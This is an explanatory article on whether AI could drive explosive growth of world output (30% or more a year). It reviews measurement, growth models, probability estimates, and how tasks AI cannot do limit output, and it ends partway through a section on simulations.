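# Explosive growth of world output from AI: the models, the scenarios through 2027 and the bottlenecks

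## World output, its growth and what counts as explosive

Explosive growth is a hypothetical period in which the world economy grows by 30% a year or more, about ten times its pace since 1900. Interest in the idea comes mostly from people who study artificial intelligence. In standard growth models, output grows slowly in large part because firms can buy more machines but cannot manufacture more workers. AI that did people's work would remove this limit. Sceptics answer that AI would remain unable to do some tasks, that experiments and construction take time, and that laws and institutions would slow its use. In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Davidson (2021) gave AI-driven explosive growth a probability of at least 10% this century. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI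 automation*, put the odds of it by 2100 at about even, but added that the evidence did not justify high confidence.

### Measuring the world economy

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of all goods and services produced in the world in a year. It is the global equivalent of a country's gross domestic product (GDP), which Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* (2025) defines as total value added, meaning the value of producers' sales minus what they paid other producers for materials. The flour in a loaf of bread therefore counts only once. Because buyers' spending becomes somebody's income, Davidson also writes GWP as the number of people multiplied by their average income. GWP can grow through either, and historically both have grown together. Income per person rose by 1.72% a year between 1900 and 2016, according to HumanProgress' *Global income is rising*, which draws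 on the Maddison Project's historical estimates. GWP grew by about 3% a year over the century, and most of the rest of that growth came from population.

Economists usually quote growth in real terms, which means adjusted for inflation. To add countries together, they also have to convert currencies. They can use market exchange rates, but a dollar buys more haircuts in India than in America, so many series use purchasing power parity (PPP), which corrects for differences in living costs. PPP also changes the world growth rate because it gives more weight to poorer countries, many of which grow faster. World growth averaged 3.3% a year over 2008–17 on PPP weights and 2.4% at market exchange rates, according to the *Statistical Appendix* (2026), the data tables that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes with its forecasts.

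The world economy will produce a little over $128 trillion in 2026 at market exchange rates, according to IMF forecasts from October reported in Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026). An ordinary year's growth of 3% would add just under $4 trillion to that, while 30% growth would add about $38 trillion, more than the $32.64 trillion the IMF forecasts for the annual output of the United States.

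Growth compounds, so the gap between 3% and 30% widens quickly. If output grows at a rate *g* each year, the time it takes to double is

ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*)

which comes to about 23 years at 3% and 2.6 years at 30%. A decade at 3% makes the economy a third larger, while a decade at 30% makes it almost fourteen times larger. Davidson translates this into familiar changes. Britain and America took from 1880 to 1950 to electrify their factories and homes; at ten times the speed they would have needed seven years. The path from the first commercial mobile phone in 1983, which cost about $10,000 and ran for half an hour, to 3.5 billion smartphone users in 2021 would have taken four.

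### The historical record

Growth of 3% a year is recent. Ten thousand years ago, by the estimates Davidson uses, GWP took around 3,000 years to double, which is growth of roughly 0.02% a year. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, looked for cases where output doubled without first doubling more slowly, and found a doubling in 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC. Until about 1700 a doubling still took centuries, and by 1900 it took 20 to 30 years. The early estimates are uncertain enough, Davidson notes, to be compatible with roughly constant growth from 5000 BC to AD 1500, but the acceleration since then is not in doubt.

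Growth has since stopped accelerating. Income per person in the richest countries has grown at a fairly steady rate since 1900, and world growth sped up until about 1960 largely because poorer countries were catching up. *A World of Change*, which looks back from half a century later, describes the world economy in June 1964 as having its best ten years since the Second World War. Growth reached 6 to 7% in some years of that boom. The only recent year to match it was 2021, at 6.7% in the IMF's figures. Macrobond's *The sluggish 2020s extend a multi-decade plateau in global growth* describes that post-Covid rebound as the fastest growth since the 1970s. The record year since 1950 depends on the dataset and its weights, but no year came near 10%.

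Individual countries have grown faster than the world as a whole. The American economy grew by an average of about 12% a year during the Second World War and by nearly 19% in 1942, when the government was filling factories that the Depression had left idle. China averaged 8.3% a year over 2008–17, according to the IMF, and reached about 15% in 1984. Japan and South Korea had peak years of between 12% and 15% in the 1960s and 1970s. Mint's *IMF raises India's growth forecast for FY27 and FY28* (2026) reports an IMF forecast of 10.7% growth in 2026 for Taiwan, which makes much of the world's AI hardware. The American rate in 1942, the highest of these, was less than two thirds of the 30% threshold, and the wartime boom lasted only a few years.

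### The threshold, and why it starts from the previous peak

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as a year in which real GWP exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. The comparison with the earlier peak matters because an economy recovering from a crash can grow very fast while it is still poorer than before. In the IMF's tables, Macao's output fell by 54.4% in 2020 and grew by 75.3% in 2023. A rule based on growth over the previous year would count 2023 as explosive, even though output was still about a fifth below its 2019 level. Measuring from the peak also gives a smaller figure for the world's rebound in 2021, when GWP was 6.7% above 2020 but only 3.8% above 2019.

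Guyana passes if the rule is applied to a single country. Oil began to flow from its offshore fields at the end of 2019, and its output then grew by 43.5% in 2020, 63.3% in 2022, 33.8% in 2023 and 43.8% in 2024, with no crash beforehand. By 2025 its economy was more than six times its size in 2019. So growth of this kind is possible in national accounts. But Guyana is tiny, and it imported the rigs and engineers and sold the oil to other countries, whereas the world as a whole has no outside economy to trade with.

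Erdil and Besiroglu's definition also refers to output as statistical agencies measure it, under conditions at least as good as those in today's leading economies, including how agencies account for new kinds of product. Even a large improvement in people's lives from AI would not count unless it appeared in those figures.

### Capital, labour and productivity

Growth models start from a production function, an equation that relates what an economy puts in to what it gets out. One of the simple versions that Erdil and Besiroglu use is

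*Y* = *A* × *L*^0.7 × *K*^0.3

Here *Y* is output, *L* is labour and *K* is capital (machines, buildings and computers). *A* is productivity, or how much the economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. It rises with better technology and organisation.

Doubling capital while the workforce stays the same raises output by only 23% in this equation, because 2^0.3 is about 1.23. Economists call this diminishing returns. Davidson gives the example of laptops. The first billion good laptops, given to the workers who most need them, raise output noticeably, but after ten billion, another billion add very little because there is nobody left to use them. Doubling both labour and capital exactly doubles output, which is called constant returns to scale. Returns are increasing when doubling every input more than doubles output. This can happen once ideas count as an input, since every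 factory can use the same invention at once.

Capital is an accumulable input, meaning that society can increase it by investing part of its output, while human labour largely is not. Much of the dispute about AI and growth concerns what happens to equations like this one if *L* becomes something that firms can build.

The remaining term is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. Suppose wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines. If firms respond by using 1% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 1, as it always is in the equation above. If they use 0.5% more, it is 0.5. At zero, inputs must be used in fixed proportions, so a second lorry adds nothing without a second driver. For capital and labour in the United States, Erdil and Besiroglu cite a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87. When the elasticity is below 1,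 the scarce input increasingly limits output, and adding more of the plentiful one cannot raise output past a ceiling. The same logic applies to tasks. A bottleneck task is one whose limited supply holds down total output however plentiful everything else becomes.

### AI that can do the work, and output that rises

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has many definitions. In his later work on the speed of AI progress, Tom Davidson uses the term for AI that can perform about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. This definition excludes physical tasks such as laying bricks or changing a patient's dressing, so AGI could exist while useful robots were still rare.

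He also requires more than a successful demonstration before counting a task as automatable. AI can *readily automate* a task if it can do the task, enough copies can run to meet demand, and firms could profitably make the switch within a year if they prioritized it. Because firms may not prioritize it, people could go on doing a readily automatable task for years.

AI's capability is different from its effect on output. A model may score far higher than its predecessor on a test of legal reasoning while law firms produce exactly what they did the month before. The effect on output is also different from the headline growth rate, because it is measured against what output would have been in the same year without AI, which nobody observes. AI can therefore add to output in a year when growth does not rise. In October 2026 the IMF forecast world growth of 3.1% for the year, an ordinary figure,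 and attributed it partly to AI investment that was offsetting an energy shock from war in the Middle East, as reported in Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026).

Economists also distinguish a level effect, a one-time rise in how much the economy produces, from a growth effect, a lasting rise in how fast it expands. The two can look the same in a given year but lead to very different outcomes over a lifetime. Suppose automation makes the world ten times richer and growth then returns to 3%. If the change takes thirty years, growth averages 8% during that time. If it takes eight, growth averages 33% and passes the explosive threshold, even though the long-run growth rate hasn't changed. Erdil and Besiroglu accept this as one route to explosive growth, though they consider it less well supported than the routes that depend on a growing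 AI workforce. Evidence against a permanent acceleration is therefore not by itself evidence against explosive growth. A critic would also have to show that the transition would be slow or the gain small.

### Two hard cases

AI could make half of all goods and services 10,000 times cheaper to produce and still only double real output, if the cost of the rest stayed the same and people wanted the two halves in fixed proportions. A basket that cost $100, with $50 spent on each half, would then cost about $50, so the same money income would buy two of them. If the affected goods became only ten times cheaper, the basket would cost $55 and output would rise by 82%. The further thousandfold improvement adds only about 10% more output because buyers end up spending almost nothing on the cheap half, and statisticians weight goods by what people spend on them.

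Fixed proportions are an extreme assumption. When goods become cheap people usually buy more of them, and the result depends heavily on how much more. With an elasticity of substitution σ between the two halves, and costs that fall by a factor *m* in one of them, real output is multiplied by

[½ × *m*^(σ−1) + ½]^(1/(σ−1))

or, when σ is exactly 1, by the square root of *m*.

| Elasticity between the two halves | Half of goods 10 times cheaper | Half of goods 10,000 times cheaper |
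|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | output × 1.8 | output × 2.0 |
| 0.5 | output × 2.3 | output × 3.9 |
| 1 | output × 3.2 | output × 100 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, no fall in cost can raise output more than fourfold, while at 1 there is no ceiling. Whether any of these cases counts as explosive depends on how quickly output grows. A doubling within one year would easily qualify, but a doubling over a decade is growth of 7% a year. GWP is therefore a poor way to detect powerful AI, which could transform half the economy without taking growth anywhere near 30%. But the modest growth figure is a defensible measure of how much more people can have of what they want, since what they still lack is in the half of the economy that has not become cheaper.

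An investment boom can raise output before anyone has become more productive. A data centre adds to GDP in the year it is built, whether or not its computers turn out to be useful. In October 2026 the IMF described something close to this, with large sums going into chips, data centres and power generation ahead of any widespread improvement in productivity, as Mint reports. National figures also divide the effect between countries. When an American company buys imported chips, American investment rises, but the imports are subtracted when GDP is calculated. The IMF expects this to offset the boost from AI in the United States, according to Khaleej Times. The chips count towards the GDP of the countries that make them. For the world as a whole, imports and exports cancel, so GWP includes the whole boom.

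The definition of explosive growth applies whatever the cause, so an investment boom could qualify in principle, but in practice the economy would run out of available workers first. Reaching the 30% threshold through investment alone would take about $38 trillion of additional construction and equipment in one year. With productivity unchanged, the workers and factories needed to produce it would have to be idle beforehand or move from other industries, whose output would then fall. The wartime United States could draw on millions of unemployed people, and even its fastest annual growth was well below 30%.

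## Why growth models predict an explosion when AI can replace labour

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, the full version of his study for Open Philanthropy, sets out why growth would accelerate if AI could stand in for workers. The argument has five steps:

1. Production takes labour as well as capital, so a shortage of workers eventually holds output down.
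2. AI, with robots for the physical work, can do what workers do.
3. Firms can turn output into more AI and more robots, so labour becomes an accumulable input.
4. Everyone can use the same idea at once. Twice as many workers and machines therefore produce twice as much with the ideas that already exist, and better ideas raise output further.
5. The extra output pays for more AI workers and more research, which raise output again, and by a larger proportion each time.

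AGI covers only cognitive tasks, and the argument also requires machines that can do physical work. Davidson gives a deliberately extreme example in which Google announces tomorrow that it has robots that can do anything a human labourer can do, for less money.

### Growth from copying workers and machines

Suppose machines do all the work and technology stands still. Twice as many machines then produce twice as much, which is the case of constant returns. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, writes the growth rate of such an economy as

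*g* = *s* × *q* − *δ*

where *s* is the share of output that people save and invest, *q* is the output that one unit of capital produces in a year, and *δ* is the fraction of capital that wears out. If people save 25% of output, 5% of capital wears out each year, and it takes $3 of capital to produce $1 of annual output (*q* = 0.33), the economy grows by about 3% a year. To grow by 30% it would need a *q* of 1.4, which means machines that produce their own value in under nine months.

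A *q* of 0.33 gives an ordinary growth rate of 3%, but when machines also supply the labour, *q* stays at 0.33 and that growth can continue without new inventions. In an economy that still needs people, *q* falls as capital accumulates. With the exponents of 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for capital used earlier, doubling the capital with the same workforce cuts *q* from 0.33 to 0.20. Saving 25% of output then barely replaces the capital that wears out, and the capital stock stops growing until better technology or more workers arrive.

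Whether full automation produces an explosion in this simple case therefore depends on how large *q* would be. Latham-Proença admits to having no credible estimate of it for a capital stock made up of robots, data centres, power systems, factories and mines. Erdil and Besiroglu approach the problem through the price of an AI worker. They take an economy with constant returns to labour and capital, fit it to American figures (165 million workers and $70 trillion of capital), and let investment buy either ordinary capital or AI workers. Growth passes 30% a year if one AI worker costs no more than

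$150,000 × *s*^(10/7)

The cost figure is based on the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second. If software used computing power as efficiently as the brain does, hardware equivalent to one worker would cost about $15,000. The condition then holds if people save at least 20% of output, a normal rate in Western countries. In the earlier formula, 30% growth from 20% saving implies a *q* of about 1.5.

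This calculation makes 30% growth plausible without new inventions, but small changes in its assumptions undo that result. It ignores wear and tear, although its hardware price assumes that a chip lasts three years. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that if 30% of the capital wore out each year, the saving rate would have to be about 40%, which some East Asian countries have reached. If the brain does ten times as much computation as assumed, the upper end of the estimates they discuss, an AI worker would cost $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produces. The price of computation has halved about every two and a half years, a pace that would make up the tenfold difference in a little over eight years. But the $15,000 also leaves out the robot body, and industrial robots for jobs such as spot welding cost around $100,000 each.

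### Why research makes the growth rate itself rise

Doubling the workers and machines doubles output even if nobody invents anything. If their designs also improve, output more than doubles, and these increasing returns make growth accelerate.

Erdil and Besiroglu write output in an automated economy as

*Y* = *A* × *K*^β

where *K* is all capital, including the AI workers, *A* is productivity, and β is 1 if copying every physical input exactly doubles output. Research raises *A*, but each improvement takes more effort than the one before. Let *r* be the returns to research, meaning the number of times productivity doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Growth accelerates when

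*r* + β > 1

The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate *r* at 0.32 for the American economy, so doubling all past research effort raises productivity by about 25%. While human workers remain necessary, capital's exponent, β, is about 0.3. The sum of β and *r* is then 0.62, and the feedback from output to capital and research fades out. If machines do all the work, β rises to about 1 and the sum to 1.32. Doubling both capital and past research effort then multiplies output by 2.5.

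The table applies these numbers to the slow-growing automated economy above, which has a saving rate of 25%, depreciation of 5% and an initial *q* of 0.33. It assumes that cumulative research effort grows at the same rate as capital.

| Times capital has doubled | Output per unit of capital (*q*) | Growth of output per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 4% |
| 2 | 0.51 | 10% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 6 | 1.25 | 35% |

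Increasing returns guarantee that growth speeds up, because each round of investment makes capital more productive for the next. How soon the acceleration becomes noticeable depends largely on the cost of AI labour. On these assumptions, the growth rate takes about 45 years to reach 30%, because the first doublings are slow. If AI workers cost $15,000 each at the start, it would reach 30% almost immediately.

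### The long-run record

The same feedback may have operated for most of history. Davidson argues that more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. Labour therefore grew with output, and growth accelerated, as the models predict. From about 1880, families in the richest countries had fewer children as they grew richer. Extra output then raised incomes instead of population, and growth in those countries stopped accelerating.

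Davidson's colleague David Roodman fitted a model of the older feedback to estimates of GWP going back to 10,000 BC. In his data, growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BC, 0.3% around AD 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, so the second tenfold rise took much less time than the first. Davidson reports that the fitted model's median estimate for the first year of growth above 30% is 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065. This estimate uses no information about AI. It is roughly when the explosion would come if more output still led to more people, as it did before 1880. Growth since 1960 has been slower than the model implies, but growth during the Industrial Revolution was faster, which suggests that something besides a smooth feedback was at work then.

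Some independent evidence supports the feedback. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer compared five regions of the world that had been cut off from one another since the end of the last ice age. They ranked in the same order by technology in 1500 as by population in 10,000 BC, a match that chance would produce once in 120 tries. But Eurasia also had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia, which would have helped it whatever its population. Most papers on very long-run growth put more weight on a one-time change around the Industrial Revolution. That view makes a further jump harder to predict from history, though a second change of the same kind remains possible.

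Growth at the technological frontier has been steady for more than a century, through electricity, cars and computers, which is evidence against an explosion. Davidson gives this record more weight than the ancient data when forecasting the near future, but he argues that the best explanation for it supports the case for an explosion. He is about 75% confident that growth stayed steady because the population, and with it the number of researchers, kept growing while ideas became harder to find. This theory predicts slower growth over the rest of the century as population growth slows, but an explosion if AI can take the place of the missing people. A rival explanation is that research ran into more sharply diminishing returns after 1900. Davidson checked this against several models and found that growth would have kept accelerating despite the diminishing returns of the 20th century if richer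 societies had kept having more children.

### Which kinds of automation are enough

AI could take over the production of goods and services, or research, or both. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) review the economic literature and work out what each case would do to long-run growth. A revised version appeared in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026.

According to Trammell and Korinek, automating production is enough to change the growth regime, even if people still do all the research. This requires the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which is 1 or less today, to rise above 1, so that enough capital can make up for any shortage of workers. Capital can then drive growth by itself, and if technology also improves at a constant pace, the growth rate keeps rising, as with robots that double in number one year and triple the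 next. Labour's share of income falls towards zero. If such machines can be built, ordinary growth will eventually raise wages enough to make them worth buying, even if they never become cheaper.

Automating research alone raises growth much less, because production still needs workers. With returns to research of about a third, it raises the long-run growth rate of technology from a third of the population growth rate to a half, or from 0.33% to 0.5% a year if the population grows by 1% a year. There could be a large temporary surge first. Trammell and Korinek calculate that Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers, if software were as capable and efficient as the brain. That capacity had been doubling every ten months. Technology developed during the surge could include the machines that automate everything else.

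When AI automates both, growth accelerates without limit in their main model for any positive returns to research. Natural resources weaken this result less than one might expect. Suppose land and minerals are in fixed supply and earn 5% of income, slightly more than their actual share. With technology improving at 1% a year, the economy would grow by 1.5% a year in the long run if capital earned a third of income, as it does now, and by 20% if it also earned labour's share. Automating research would raise growth further. If output needs resources in nearly fixed proportions, however, growth eventually slows, though probably after a long period of acceleration.

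### The transition to full automation

These results describe the long run but not the path to it. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model work as many small tasks that differ in how much computation a machine needs to do them. Automation steadily reaches harder tasks, and the outcome depends on how many hard tasks there are. Korinek and Suh simulate four cases.

- **Business as usual.** There is no limit to how hard tasks can be. Machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year but never finish, and growth continues at about the pace of the past century.
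- **Baseline AGI.** The human brain sets an upper limit on difficulty, and machines can do everything within 20 years.
- **Aggressive AGI.** Machines reach the same point within five years.
- **A bout of automation.** Machines quickly take over a large share of tasks, but a long tail of hard ones remains. Wages collapse and then recover as capital accumulates and labour becomes scarce again.

In the two AGI cases, growth is about ten times faster than under business as usual, most clearly in the aggressive one, and wages collapse as automation nears completion. The gain in output depends largely on how much capital exists to do the newly automated work. Full automation doubles output if capital can do only as much work as the labour force, and raises it elevenfold if capital can do ten times as much.

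Even so, growth in these simulations settles at 18% a year, well short of the 30% threshold. In Latham-Proença's explanation of the figure, a unit of capital produces half its value in a year (*q* = 0.5), 10% of capital wears out, and households respond to the high returns by investing 56% of output. With the same household preferences, 30% growth would require a *q* of 0.74. The 18% also excludes feedback from research. When Korinek and Suh let machines automate innovation as well, output can take off without limit. The constant-returns case alone therefore supports a very large acceleration more firmly than an explosion in the strict sense.

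*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) applies a related approach to the years 2026 to 2030, and considers scenarios of modest, substantial and extreme change. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030.

### Objections to the models

The models already allow for ideas getting harder to find, which critics often raise as an objection. It has taken ever more researchers to keep productivity growing at the same rate, and an *r* of 0.32 is a measure of this. If doubling every physical input doubles output, any positive returns to research are enough for growth to accelerate. The objection has more force if some inputs cannot be copied. With β at 0.6, for example, β and *r* sum to 0.92 and growth no longer accelerates. Some economists also doubt the models' theory of research. If experiments have to be done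 in sequence, extra researchers soon add nothing. Firms may also hold back on research because faster progress means that a rival's invention will sooner destroy the profits from their own. Trammell and Korinek note that in such models, automating research may fail to raise growth, though automating production still would.

Another objection is that output may be harder to increase when the number of consumers does not grow with it. When the human population doubles, the new people both produce and consume, so nobody has to live differently. AI workers do not consume in the models, so output can grow by 30% a year only if existing people consume or invest 30% more each year. Erdil and Besiroglu see some truth in this, especially if AI does little for research, but they answer that raising everyone in the world to the living standards of the richest would already increase output by orders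 of magnitude, without any new kinds of product.

The models are also being applied to conditions that no one has observed. No economy has had an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour reliably above 1, and none has grown by 30% a year without unusual circumstances such as Guyana's oil. Taken literally, some of the equations have output reaching infinity on a particular date. Davidson replies that every model has a range in which it applies, and that these would fail long before infinity as physical limits took over. He adds that growth of 0.3% in 1400 and 3% in 1900 was also outside all earlier experience. This is a good answer to the claim that 30% growth is impossible because it has never happened. But it does not show that equations fitted to an economy of human workers still hold when there are hardly any, which Erdil and Besiroglu give as one of their reasons for avoiding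 high confidence. Still, someone who thinks economists do not understand why growth sped up in the past has little basis for ruling out another acceleration.

Economists in general have been more sceptical. In the survey of growth forecasts to 2100 that Davidson used, every expert thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average. But the survey did not mention AI or the acceleration of growth before 1900, and the respondents rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10.

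Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AI able to replace workers could cause explosive growth, though they accept that new technologies in general, including fusion power, are unlikely to. Electricity, cars and computers changed daily life without raising the growth rate. They treat AI differently because labour is the only input that is both essential to production and impossible to accumulate. A cheaper source of energy would not relieve the shortage of workers. Their argument depends on AI being able to replace workers across most of the economy. If AI replaced them only in some jobs, it would resemble the automation of the past century, which raised output without making growth accelerate, and how much output it could add would depend on the remaining tasks.

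In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus looked in American data for early signs of explosive growth, such as a rising share of income going to capital or a rapidly growing share of information technology in the capital stock, and did not find them. Trammell and Korinek report that updating his tests to 2025 did not change the result. Davidson took the absence of signs as a reason to doubt an explosion within about twenty years of 2021. Trammell and Korinek are less reassured, because an explosion that began with automated research would give little warning in economic statistics. Their point is fair, but it also means that ordinary growth figures can do little to test this version of the theory.

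### How likely the argument makes an explosion

Davidson got his probability of more than 10% for this century by multiplying two estimates. He put the chance of developing sufficiently advanced AI in time at over 30%, and the chance that such AI would cause explosive growth at over one third. The first estimate predates ChatGPT and now looks low, given how far AI has advanced since. The second depends mostly on bottlenecks such as building sites and regulation, which Davidson said he had spent very little time on. He thought it less likely than not that a bottleneck would keep growth below 30%.

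Erdil and Besiroglu went through the bottlenecks and other objections one by one, giving each a verbal weight.

| Argument | Weight |
|---|---|
| *For:* research and an AI workforce give increasing returns | Moderately strong |
| *For:* the AI workforce could grow fast without new technology | Some support; they do not strongly endorse the calculation |
| *For:* automation within a few years would raise output many times over | Weaker than the other arguments for |
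| *Against:* regulation stops or delays AI | Unlikely to block explosive growth |
| *Against:* land, energy or slow investment hold output back | Unlikely |
| *Against:* automation takes many decades | Unlikely |
| *Against:* AI is too unreliable or unsafe to use widely | Unlikely |
| *Against:* official statistics miss the growth | Unlikely |
| *Against:* research proves harder than expected | Very unlikely |
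| *Against:* people prefer goods and services from other people | Very unlikely |
| *Against:* earlier technologies did not speed up growth | Very unlikely |
| *Against:* the laws of physics set a limit | Very unlikely |

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AGI, meaning AI that can do most or all of the work in the economy, arrives this century. Objections that are each unlikely to succeed can still add up to about even odds that at least one does. If five independent objections each had a 15% chance, at least one would succeed 56% of the time. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections are not independent. If large numbers of AI workers are very good at solving problems, they will find ways around several bottlenecks at once. If they are less useful, investment will be weaker, automation slower and regulation easier to maintain.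 The chance that at least one objection succeeds is therefore smaller than it would be if they were independent, and Erdil and Besiroglu consider any probability of explosive growth below 20%, given such AI, unreasonably low.

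## How far tasks that AI cannot do hold back output

Most models that predict an explosion assume that machines can do all the work. AI may do a third or a half of the work long before it can do all of it, and how far output rises at that stage depends on the work that people still have to do. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, illustrates this with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal called an O-ring failed. Better engines would not have saved it. Jones calls such a part a weak link, or bottleneck. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes his remark that a desk today holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet nobody sitting at one is 100 million times more productive.

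### A production function made of tasks

Growth economists put numbers on this by dividing production into tasks and combining them with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function:

*Y* = (*a*₁*Y*₁^ρ + *a*₂*Y*₂^ρ + … + *a*ₙ*Y*ₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here *Y* is total output, *Y*₁ is the amount of task 1 that gets done, and *a*₁ is that task's weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. The function raises the amount of each task to the power ρ, takes the weighted average, and then raises that average to the power 1/ρ.

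The parameter ρ (rho) measures how well an abundance of one task makes up for a shortage of another. It is another way to express the elasticity of substitution σ, since ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. An elasticity of 1 gives a ρ of zero, and any elasticity below 1 gives a negative ρ. A very large number raised to a negative power is close to zero, so when ρ is negative, an extremely plentiful task adds almost nothing to the sum, and the scarce tasks determine the total. The bottleneck gets tighter as ρ becomes more negative.

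### Two bounds on the gain

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) uses a function of this kind to find the least and the most that partial automation could add to output. Suppose people do all the tasks, every task has the same weight, workers are spread evenly across the tasks, and AI then takes over a share *x* of them.

The displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, each of which now has 1/(1 − *x*) times as many people. If AI takes half the tasks, for example, twice as many people work on each of the others. AI must do at least as much of each task it takes over as people do of each remaining task, because otherwise it would not have replaced them. The amount done of every task, and therefore total output, rises to at least 1/(1 − *x*) times its previous level, whatever the value of ρ.

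AI could also do far more of its tasks than people ever did. In the limit its output is unlimited, the automated tasks drop out of the sum, and only the human tasks are left:

[(1 − *x*) × (1/(1 − *x*))^ρ]^(1/ρ) = (1/(1 − *x*))^(1 + 1/(−ρ))

In the exponent, the 1 represents the gain from moving workers to the remaining tasks, and 1/(−ρ) represents the further gain from having as much AI work as anyone could use. Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which means an elasticity of two thirds and an exponent of 3. Automating half of all tasks then multiplies output by between 2 and 8. Automating a fifth multiplies it by between 1.25 and about 2, and automating three quarters multiplies it by between 4 and 64.

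### What a 30% jump would take

To raise output by 30%, AI would have to automate 23% of tasks on the lower bound, since 1/(1 − 0.23) is about 1.3. On the upper bound, with ρ at −0.5, it would have to automate only about 8%, since (1/(1 − 0.08))^3 is also about 1.3. Ordinary growth of 3% in the same year would reduce these figures to 21% and 7.5%. Automating these tasks raises output only once, so to grow by another 30% the following year, the economy would have to automate a further 23% (or 8%) of the tasks that people were still doing.

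These figures assume that displaced workers start new jobs at once and do them as well as the people already there. But an insurance clerk who loses her job in March is unlikely to be a competent electrician by December, and until she finds other work her labour adds nothing to output. The figures also assume that firms everywhere use AI as soon as it can do a task. Davidson lists both assumptions among the limitations of his framework.

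The simple version also leaves out capital, although the workers who move need tools and buildings. If the capital stock stays the same and labour has the exponent of 0.7 used earlier, the lower-bound requirement rises from 23% of tasks to 31%. Davidson's full model reserves some tasks for machinery and equipment. His "wild guess" is that unlimited AI doing every cognitive task, with no additional capital, would raise output about sixfold, whereas the simple formulas would put no limit on the gain once AI did everything.

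### Why automated work becomes a smaller part of the economy

When AI makes some tasks plentiful their price falls, and if ρ is negative the price falls by more than the quantity rises. Buyers therefore spend a shrinking share of their income on the automated tasks and a growing share on everything else. This is the Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol. In the CES function, spending on task 1 as a share of the total is

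*a*₁ × (*Y*₁/*Y*)^ρ

which falls whenever *Y*₁ grows faster than *Y*. The table applies this to an economy in which AI has taken over half the tasks, the workers have moved to the other half, and ρ is −0.5.

| AI's output per task, relative to people's on the remaining tasks | Total output | Share of spending on automated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | × 2.0 | 50% |
| 10 times | × 4.6 | 24% |
| 100 times | × 6.6 | 9% |
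| 10,000 times | × 7.8 | 1% |

Output rises most while AI is still fairly expensive. Raising AI's output from 100 times people's to 10,000 times adds only 19% to total output. Davidson notes that the Baumol effect reduces the share of GDP spent on automated tasks without cancelling the rise in GDP. Low spending on AI services is therefore weak evidence that AI has done little for output.

Something similar has happened to computers. The number of transistors on a chip has grown about 50-million-fold since the 1970s. But *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) shows from official statistics that the share of American business income going to owners of computers rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom, and has since fallen to 3.0%. Computers became cheaper faster than firms found uses for more of them, as expected with an elasticity below 1.

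### Jones on weak links

Jones worked out the theory earlier with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). As Jones and Tonetti summarise it, that paper treats AI as a continuation of automation and assumes that machines take over tasks along a fixed path. Automation concentrates workers on fewer tasks, which makes labour more productive, but it also spreads the existing capital over more tasks. Bottlenecks may limit growth even when most tasks are automated. Growth can still explode if AI does all the work of producing both goods and ideas.

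Jones and Tonetti attach numbers to the argument. They set σ at 0.3, which corresponds to a ρ of about −2.3, and begin with an extreme case in which some part of the economy becomes infinitely productive overnight. Output is then multiplied by

(1/(1 − *s*))^(1/(−ρ))

where *s* is that part's share of GDP. Software is about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise output by roughly 1%, or 2% if the elasticity were 0.5. Cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, would add 18%.

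The formula is Davidson's upper bound without the 1 in the exponent, because Jones and Tonetti leave out the displaced workers. If everyone who lost a cognitive job could do physical work instead, labour on the physical tasks would double, and the gain would be 48% instead of 18%. The next table gives the share of tasks that AI would have to automate for a 30% jump, again in an economy where people start out doing every task.

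| | Davidson's ρ (−0.5) | Jones and Tonetti's ρ (−2.3) |
|---|---|---|
| AI only matches people; workers move | 23% | 23% |
| AI output unlimited; workers move | 8% | 17% |
| AI output unlimited; displaced workers idle | 12% | 46% |

When a bottleneck is tight, output depends more on what displaced workers do next than on how good AI becomes. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that large gains will not come until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. His slides for a May 2026 talk add that strengthening 17 of 20 links without limit can have modest effects. With his elasticity and equal tasks, output would a little more than double if the displaced workers stayed idle, but would rise fifteenfold if they all moved to the remaining three tasks.

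### The simulations

To estimate the pace of automation, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and judge what share of them machines did in each decade. In its estimates for American private business, that share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. This means machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

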